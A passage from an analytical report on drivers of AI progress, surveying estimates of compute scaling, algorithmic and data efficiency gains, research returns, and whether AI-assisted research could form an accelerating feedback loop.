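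These findings conflict less than they seem to, because compute is a fairly reliable guide to capability within one laboratory's training recipe and a much rougher one across the industry. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss tracks ability closely as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. A laboratory can keep the data fixed in its own experiments, but models from different companies and years learn from different data. They also get different training after pretraining, which can raise benchmark scores substantially without extra pretraining compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

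### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Other fields have used computers long enough to provide decades of evidence. Thompson, Ge and Manso collected records of performance and computing power in five of them for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for.

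| Field | Data points | Variation explained | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 88% | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 104 | 49% | 246 Elo points |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast length | 73–94% | Temperature error about 0.3°F smaller |
| Protein folding | 5 | 87% | 6.7 points out of 100 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 33 | 85% | Success rate 43 percentage points higher |

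In all five fields, each additional gain of the same size required multiplying computing power again, the same pattern that Altman describes for AI. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow as computing power grows more slowly.

The percentages in the table are much less certain than that pattern. Computing power, program quality and performance all rose for decades, so a straight-line fit attributes to computing power any gains from better methods that arrived at the same time. Hippke's experiment with Stockfish showed that such methods greatly improved performance in chess. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate includes the effect of the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing power.

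Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether larger increases in computing power from one data point to the next came with larger improvements. The share of variation that computing power explained fell to 3% in chess, 24% in Go and 18% in oil exploration. For weather it was 37% at three days ahead and no more than 8% at longer ranges. They argue that this test misses delayed benefits because programmers need time to make use of new machines. That is a fair point, but the fall from 88% to 3% suggests that the chess result depends heavily on computing power and performance both rising over a long period. The estimate for Go held up better, falling from 246 to 209 Elo points for a tenfold increase in computing power.

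The data on proteins and oil is limited. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate computing power. The oil result covers only BP, because Thompson and colleagues had too few records for ExxonMobil and Total and did not trust Chevron's. They also removed the long-term trend from BP's results, because easy wells run out, so the 85% refers only to the variation that remained.

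Experiments that change only the computing power give better evidence of cause and effect. Weather services run them before buying new computers. For proteins, the Rosetta@home project ran the same method with more computation. On the hardest kind of problem, ten times the computing power added 0.3 points out of 100 according to the study's regression table, but 3% according to its text. Either figure is less than half of the 6.7 points in the main comparison, where the methods also changed. More computing power did help in these fields, but probably by less than the headline percentages suggest.

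### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a different scaling curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve as compute multiplies, rising slowly at first, then faster, then leveling off at a ceiling. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and has reached the halfway point of 50%. On a typical curve of this kind, ten times the compute would bring it to about 75%, and another ten times would add only about five more points.

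Developers can rarely predict where performance will level off as they add compute. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), this usually happens only at budgets far beyond those of most training runs. Below that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results about as well as a curve that levels off. Both formulas gave reliable forecasts in mathematics for up to twice the compute, but results in coding and planning were noisier. A forecast over one doubling is a much weaker basis for a large investment than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a thousandfold increase in compute.

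In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare the returns from reinforcement learning compute with those from inference compute. He estimates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute raised the scores of OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88%.

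Increases of that size were possible because developers started from a very low base. A laboratory that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to half, without buying more chips. After that, giving reinforcement learning the whole budget would only double the amount, and any further increase would require more total compute. With total compute growing 4x a year, another 10,000-fold increase would take more than six years. A new training method can therefore speed up progress temporarily, even if total compute grows no faster.

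Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's ratio is best read as a rough estimate for a few OpenAI models, and a better training method could change it.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Ord (2025) divided the improvement on three benchmarks into gains that appeared without longer reasoning and gains from using more inference compute, which made up 82%, 63% and 92% of the total. This split understates the contribution of reinforcement learning, because the longer reasoning was useful only after that training.

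Krajewski and colleagues measured a simpler use of inference compute, in which a model makes several attempts at a programming problem and succeeds if any of them works. More attempts raised the success rate predictably, and they helped more when the model had been trained with more compute. Training and inference compute therefore make each other more useful. But in practice, someone or something has to pick out the working attempt. A computer can often do this for a program by running tests, but there is no such test for a business plan or a historical argument.

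A developer pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over every user, while a model that reasons 100 times longer costs roughly 100 times more each time it answers. But Epoch AI argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so answers that are expensive today should soon become cheap. The most capable models could still be expensive to run if each new advance depends on longer reasoning.

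## How much progress came from better algorithms, and did those need more compute?

Since 2012, developers have improved their training methods as well as making their training runs larger. Because of the better methods, training a model to a given ability takes much less compute than it once did. Estimates of the reduction range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Part of the disagreement is over whether a better method reduces compute by the same proportion in a small training run as in a very large one.

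### Measuring a compute-equivalent gain

Take an old training method A and a new one, A′. The compute-equivalent gain from A to A′ is the function f for which

A with compute C performs as well as A′ with compute C/f(C).

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines f(C) as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match a model that the old method trained with C FLOP. If f(10^17) is 8, the new method needs an eighth of 10^17 FLOP to match the old one. A "method" here is everything except the amount of compute, including the network's design, the training procedure and the balance between model size and data. Most earlier work treated f as the same at every scale.

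The direct way to find f is to train models of several sizes with both methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. Few people can afford to do this with large models, so most estimates use records of released models. A researcher picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measures how fast that amount of compute fell. These records are sparse because, as Epoch AI notes, the training compute of many models is unknown and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long.

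### Estimates from 2013 to 2026

The older estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from faster hardware in fields such as game playing, factoring large numbers and SAT solving. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

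Results of this kind depend heavily on the chosen level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed for image recognition fell at different levels of accuracy. At 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months, a fall of about 3x a year. At 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be roughly 250,000x a year. The second figure is absurd as a measure of research progress. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that it arises because early networks might have needed unlimited compute to match the best recent ones.

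Erdil and Besiroglu's solution was to fit a scaling law to all the models at once, which in effect averages over the levels. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this approach needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling formula that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The most quoted estimate comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study led by Anson Ho, which applied the same approach to language models. It used a version of Chinchilla's formula in which parameters and data become more effective at a constant rate each year. The compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss fell about threefold a year, and 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023.

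A newer estimate uses capability scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since Meta trained the models within each family in the same way but at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by

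e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6x a year.

The result depends heavily on k. The original Llama family gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Across the three families, the uncertainty range is 1x to 50x.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest widely discussed estimate. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. For each level on a capability index, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line and 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines. Overall, Scher expected a fall of about 20x over the next year, with a range of 2x to 200x.

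Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models. Many people believe that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, and such models are easy to beat with less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell from 60x to 44x, so Shah withdrew that part of the objection. He still had good reason to think the method unreliable, because the individual lines ranged from 1.15x a year to more than 19,000x. But he agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress.

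| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet | 1.7x |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss of language models | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | Models up to 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | About 6x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with existing models | 16x to 60x |

Each of these estimates measures something different, so they do not show that algorithmic progress sped up from 1.7x to 60x. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x, once later stages of training are included. He also gave a reason to doubt that figure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out in late 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. At 10x a year, it should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different.

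### Compute and time rise together

Training compute and the quality of algorithms rose together, so their effects are hard to separate, as in Thompson and colleagues' chess records. Suppose compute grows 4x a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude, and a capability index rises 1.08 points a year, as in the first section's worked example. A researcher who does not know the causes fits

index = p × (orders of magnitude of compute) + q × (years).

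Every pair of values with 0.60p + q = 1.08 fits perfectly. Algorithms provide 44% of the gain if p = 1 and q = 0.48, but none of it if p = 1.8 and q = 0. More years of the same data would not help distinguish between these pairs. Only models with unusually high or low compute for their date would help, and developers do not choose at random which models those are.

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this distorts the estimates when a laboratory's data use is related to the quality of its algorithms. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, some of the algorithms' effect is attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they instead lead without using much data,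 while weaker rivals use a huge amount to keep up, data looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high.

Whitfill's evidence favours the second case. In experiments with a fixed method, loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, but the 2024 study's exponent was about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to calculate its rate of progress, so the rate may be about nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce 3x a year to only 1.13x a year (3^(1/9) = 1.13).

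Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first-pass estimate, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between algorithms and data produced an estimate of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the correlation's sign.

Ho and colleagues partly avoided this problem by estimating the return to compute from families of models that shared a training recipe, but they had only three such families, all from one company. A better solution is to run an experiment that varies the algorithms and the compute.

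### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer instead of after it saved the most, 1.87x. The modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, saved 1.67x. A newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44x, and a newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's output, saved 1.17x. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

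The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. Multiplying the separate gains from changes made since the first transformers gives a predicted saving of 3.55x, but reversing those changes together showed only 1.33x. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer can look directly at all the earlier tokens. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted total of 21.7x over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

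The team's explanation is that the parts of a modern network are suited to one another, so an old part works worse in a new network than in the one it came from. Multiplying the gains from separate papers therefore overestimates the total, in this case almost threefold.

Three changes were too hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other research. They allowed 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3x for better data and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with all three, the total is

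7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76x.

Epoch AI's 2024 study had found 22,000x. The team then asked whether the missing gains appear only in larger models.

### LSTMs against transformers

Researchers trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They measured each design's excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest level any model could reach. It fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.089) for transformers with 2017-style parts, where C is training compute. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and about 2,400 times with one of these transformers.

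The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs about 29 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^17 FLOP, about 130 times at 10^19 and about 1,300 times at 10^22. Each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the gap. Changes to transformers since 2017 barely altered the slope of the curve, so their benefit stays about the same at every scale.

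The other change that depends on scale is the move from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. The two perform almost equally well within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but their results diverge in much larger runs. This effect was calculated from Chinchilla's formula, without training new models.

The following gains over an LSTM are for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team uses as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so their logarithms add.

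| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352x | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6x | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, but the total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. Better data and many small improvements could explain the gap, as could an error in the slopes.

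The study's main weakness is possible error in the slopes. The largest runs probably used a few times 10^17 FLOP at most, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by more than four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI described an earlier version, which extrapolated even further, as "heroically extrapolating". If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even if the curves' values at 10^16 FLOP stayed the same. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs.

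Another problem with the 3.7x figure is that it relies on Chinchilla's published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give a little over 2x. This lowers the Chinchilla recipe's estimated share and raises the transformer's, but their combined share stays the same because the scaling runs determine the product of the two gains.

The finding that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress is more reliable than any of the totals, and it held in all the team's sensitivity tests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that the study may understate the importance of these changes. The 2.6x in the table includes a constant 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, but one other study found a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another found 20x at 10^20 FLOP, and both gains grew with compute. These two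 estimates conflict sharply, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

### Why the credit can't be divided

If an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, nobody can say how much progress came from the algorithm and how much from compute. A developer can go from an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP to a transformer trained with 10^22 by changing the design and the scale in either order. If the developer switches design first, the switch cuts the compute needed by a factor of 29, and that saving grows by another factor of 44 as the developer scales up. If the developer scales up the LSTM first, the switch cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300. Even if Anthropic is right that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, that doesn't show how much of that progress would have happened without more compute.

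The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year and invents nothing. The developer's measured algorithmic efficiency rises about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but does not rise at all if the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

Developers who use little compute have gained much less from better algorithms than those who kept scaling up. At 10^16 FLOP, the study estimates ten years of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20x, compared with 32x from hardware under Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Forethought, working from an earlier version of the results, gives a gain of 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept scaling up and 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch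 to transformers.

This changes the first section's worked example, in which training compute grew 4x a year and efficiency 3x. If the transformer's advantage grows as it did in these experiments, 4x more compute raises measured efficiency by about 1.6x by itself, and new ideas account for only about 1.9x of the 3x. Progress would then slow by about 74% if compute stopped growing, compared with 56% in the original example. If compute grew 8x a year, progress would be about 37% faster, compared with 28%.

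Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case. The usual model makes capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A leaves capability at 100, because the developer lacks the compute to use better algorithms. Doubling T raises capability to 20 × 20 = 400.

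They also give a good argument against the pessimistic reading. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to scale up. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups do now. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what researchers could do without more compute.

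DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence for that reply. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek was short of advanced chips because of US export controls. Some people doubt its figures. A run of 2.8 million chip-hours is also still very large, so the example shows that a shortage can encourage efficiency, but not that progress would continue at a small scale.

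### Better data

Some of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that larger models and more data mattered most from 2022 to 2024, and that changes to the algorithms started to matter more afterwards.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this with public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data gave a 12.0x gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave 3.7x. Together they gave about 15x over six years, or 1.57x a year. Here too, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains, which is 44x.

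Filtering out poor text may help the largest models less than small ones. Large models have enough capacity to learn from almost any text, and strict filtering leaves too little to train them on. Patel and Han also think that measuring the newer recipes by compute saved understates their benefit, which was mainly to keep very large training runs from failing.

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check on these estimates. Karpathy's nanochat project matches GPT-2's performance for about $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold fall might break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from more efficient code and 8x from better data. These numbers are guesses, but excluding hardware they imply a 100x improvement in seven years, or about 1.9x a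 year. That is well below 3x, as expected for a model too small to benefit much from scale.

Better data can also depend on someone else's compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT model with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation probably explains part of the very fast catch-up estimates, but it can't by itself produce a model that goes beyond the best existing one.

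Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that work best at scale do.

### The compute needed to invent a method

A method that helps only in huge training runs may still take little compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models those two built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

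About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on no more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and did not need a full training run to prove that they worked. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short time.

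Training the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, so a modest university laboratory could have developed the innovation that accounts for 72% of the gain in Gundlach's sum. Such a laboratory could not have found Chinchilla's recipe, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find it. The recipe also had little benefit until training runs became very large, so a team with few chips would have had little reason to look for it.

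Barnett's figures leave out a lot of compute. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often used far more compute to check that an idea still worked in a large model. Those checks matter because many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, as one of the researchers who trained GPT-4.5 has remarked. The study also covers only open models and pretraining, and it counts a minor improvement the same as the transformer. But researchers with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner, so some of the innovations above the compute limits might have been possible anyway.

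Among algorithmic innovations that needed a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount grew about 2.5x a year. This growth may only mean that researchers used the chips they had. If the trend continues, the typical such innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. Most universities would not have that much compute, but it is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

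## Do more money and more researchers produce proportionally more progress?

Barnett's figures are slight evidence that each new method takes more compute to find than the last. If so, a laboratory has to keep increasing its research budget to keep improving at the same pace. Economists have found this problem in many other industries, and they usually model it with a production function for ideas. Hanson told Moravec in 1998 that Moravec's model lacked one.

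### The economists' model

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting the standard formula, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as algorithmic efficiency or the number of transistors on a chip. I is research effort, measured by the number of researchers or by spending adjusted for prices, and θ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that year's progress, and if λ is below 1, progress less than doubles. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If β were zero, a team of fixed size could keep up the same percentage growth forever.

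Suppose λ and β are both 1, and 100 researchers double a program's efficiency in the first year. Each doubling then halves the percentage growth a given team can achieve.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time needed by 100 researchers | Researchers needed to do it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 100 |
| Second | 2 years | 200 |
| Third | 4 years | 400 |
| Fourth | 8 years | 800 |

The four doublings take 1,500 researcher-years either way. The fixed team spreads that work over 15 years, and the growing team finishes it in four.

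Starting with a larger research team, but then keeping its size constant, does little to raise the later growth rate of efficiency. After ten years, a constant team of 200 researchers would have raised efficiency to 21 times its starting level, compared with 11 times for a team of 100. But efficiency would then be growing at 9.5% a year for the larger team and 9.1% for the smaller one.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research. If effort grows at a steady rate, the technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast as effort does. At a return of 1, efficiency can triple every year only if research effort also triples every year. If effort stopped growing and λ were also 1, efficiency would multiply by about 2.1 in the next year, 1.5 in the year after that and 1.3 in the third. In the first section's worked example, efficiency kept tripling after compute stopped growing, which is too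 optimistic if research effort stops growing too.

### Moore's law took 18 times the researchers

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to their longer 2017 working paper, they estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing total research spending at about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers.

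Transistor density grew at about 35% a year the whole time (continuously compounded), so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold, but it stayed roughly the same. This is a bad precedent for the idea that growing resources speed up progress, since an enormous increase in effort produced four decades of steady growth. It gives much better support to the idea that resources matter, because on this model growth would have slowed badly without the extra researchers.

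Chips were also a favourable case. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, while the same method gives 3.4 for the US economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because better chips were worth so much that companies kept adding researchers. AI now attracts money for the same reason, so its research productivity could fall quickly even if good ideas are still fairly easy to find.

The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts, and other reasonable choices give 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold because Intel was tiny in 1971. Measuring a young AI laboratory by its own headcount will exaggerate the growth in research for the same reason.

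Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that nobody should use total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after counting labour and capital, to measure innovation. The whole-economy result depends on that measure. The objection doesn't apply to the chip result, which is based on counting transistors.

Research productivity can rise before it starts to fall. Bloom and colleagues found that it rose substantially in two categories of cancer research from 1975 to the mid-1980s. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate could reasonably argue that AI research is still in a similar phase.

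### Estimates for AI research

Erdil and colleagues applied the model to software, including the chess program Stockfish, and estimated a return to research of about 0.825 for Stockfish. At that rate, each doubling of research effort would raise efficiency by about 77% over the long run (2^0.825 ≈ 1.77), a little less than proportionally.

Estimates of how much research effort speeds up progress are weak. Researchers often can't find a measure of effort that predicts progress better than assuming effort has no effect. This doesn't mean effort is useless, because effort and efficiency both tend to rise smoothly, which makes it hard to tell from the data whether one drives the other. It is also unclear whose effort to count. Stockfish improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, an idea that came mostly from people not working on chess. And a count of researchers leaves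 out the compute they used for experiments.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1. They took Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and compared it with growth in staff and in experiment compute, both of which they also put at about 3x a year. The calculation is

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

AI research has been roughly proportional in the sense that inputs and efficiency have both tripled every year. On this model, efficiency would improve more slowly if inputs grew more slowly.

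The estimate depends heavily on the efficiency figure, though. If efficiency has been rising 10x a year, Ho's best guess in February 2026, the return is 2.1. If Whitfill's correction for selection bias is right and the true figure is about 1.13x, the return is 0.1. Plausible published numbers therefore allow anything from very steep diminishing returns to progress that outpaces spending.

### Many researchers at once

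Adding many researchers quickly produces less progress per person, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results before they can start on the next problem. If λ were 3/4, a value that Bloom and colleagues use to check their results, doubling the number of researchers would raise that year's progress by 68%, and ten times as many would raise it 5.6-fold. Their main estimates set λ at 1, which assumes no such loss, partly because nobody agrees on a better value. They expect the loss to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually.

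AI laboratories are close to the worse case, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. The loss would matter even more for AI systems that do research, because a laboratory can start thousands of copies at once. A thousandfold increase in research labour, of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, would speed up progress 178-fold if λ is 3/4 but only 32-fold if it is 1/2. Both figures assume that everything else the researchers need grows as well.

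Heavy spending also pushes up prices. Chip rental prices were up about 30% in early 2026, so a laboratory that doubled its rental budget would have got only about 54% more computing.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI research uses labour and experiment compute. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a larger team might choose its experiments more carefully and get the same result with fewer chips. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as when every promising idea needs a large test run and researchers are already waiting for chips.

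Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both possibilities:

effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table starts with equal amounts and equal weights of compute and labour, then adds labour while compute stays fixed.

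| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

At 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the research effort. The same table applies to a company that buys more chips without hiring more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Compute and labour are substitutes if a 1% change in their relative price leads companies to change the ratio of one to the other by more than 1%. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

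A second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. It replaces the amount of experiment compute with the number of frontier-sized runs that this compute could support. The price of a FLOP fell, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such run rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, evidently because they couldn't easily replace it with researchers. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless experiments grow too.

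Neither estimate deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on most companies' experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this means assuming the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (it explains 98% of the variation) is partly automatic. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

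The true answer probably lies between the two versions, depending on how well small experiments predict large ones. A laboratory can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one frontier training run, if experiments that small are informative. Scaling laws let researchers predict a large model's pretraining loss from small runs, but many methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

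Other economic models have had to assume an answer or set the problem aside. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) starts from the borderline value of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its calculation, but notes that this compute could be a strong complement to labour and so hold back progress. A laboratory could settle much of this by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their results. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

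The answer matters most if AI systems take over much of the research. Each gain in efficiency would then let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they could find further gains. Whitfill and Wu show that this loop can accelerate without extra chips if labour can replace experiments and the return to research is above 1. If labour can't replace experiments, the loop runs short of them and would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as the technology improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

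Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with a return to research of 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold boost from using Claude after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The reported boost is very likely an overestimate.

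The loop therefore seems to fall short of the threshold. But if efficiency rises 10x a year instead of 3x, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. The calculation is too sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency growth to rule out that an acceleration has already begun.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences to estimate what each input contributed by judging how much less AI capabilities would have improved if the past decade had gone differently.

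| Imagined change | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as many researchers | 25% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the work on training data | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |

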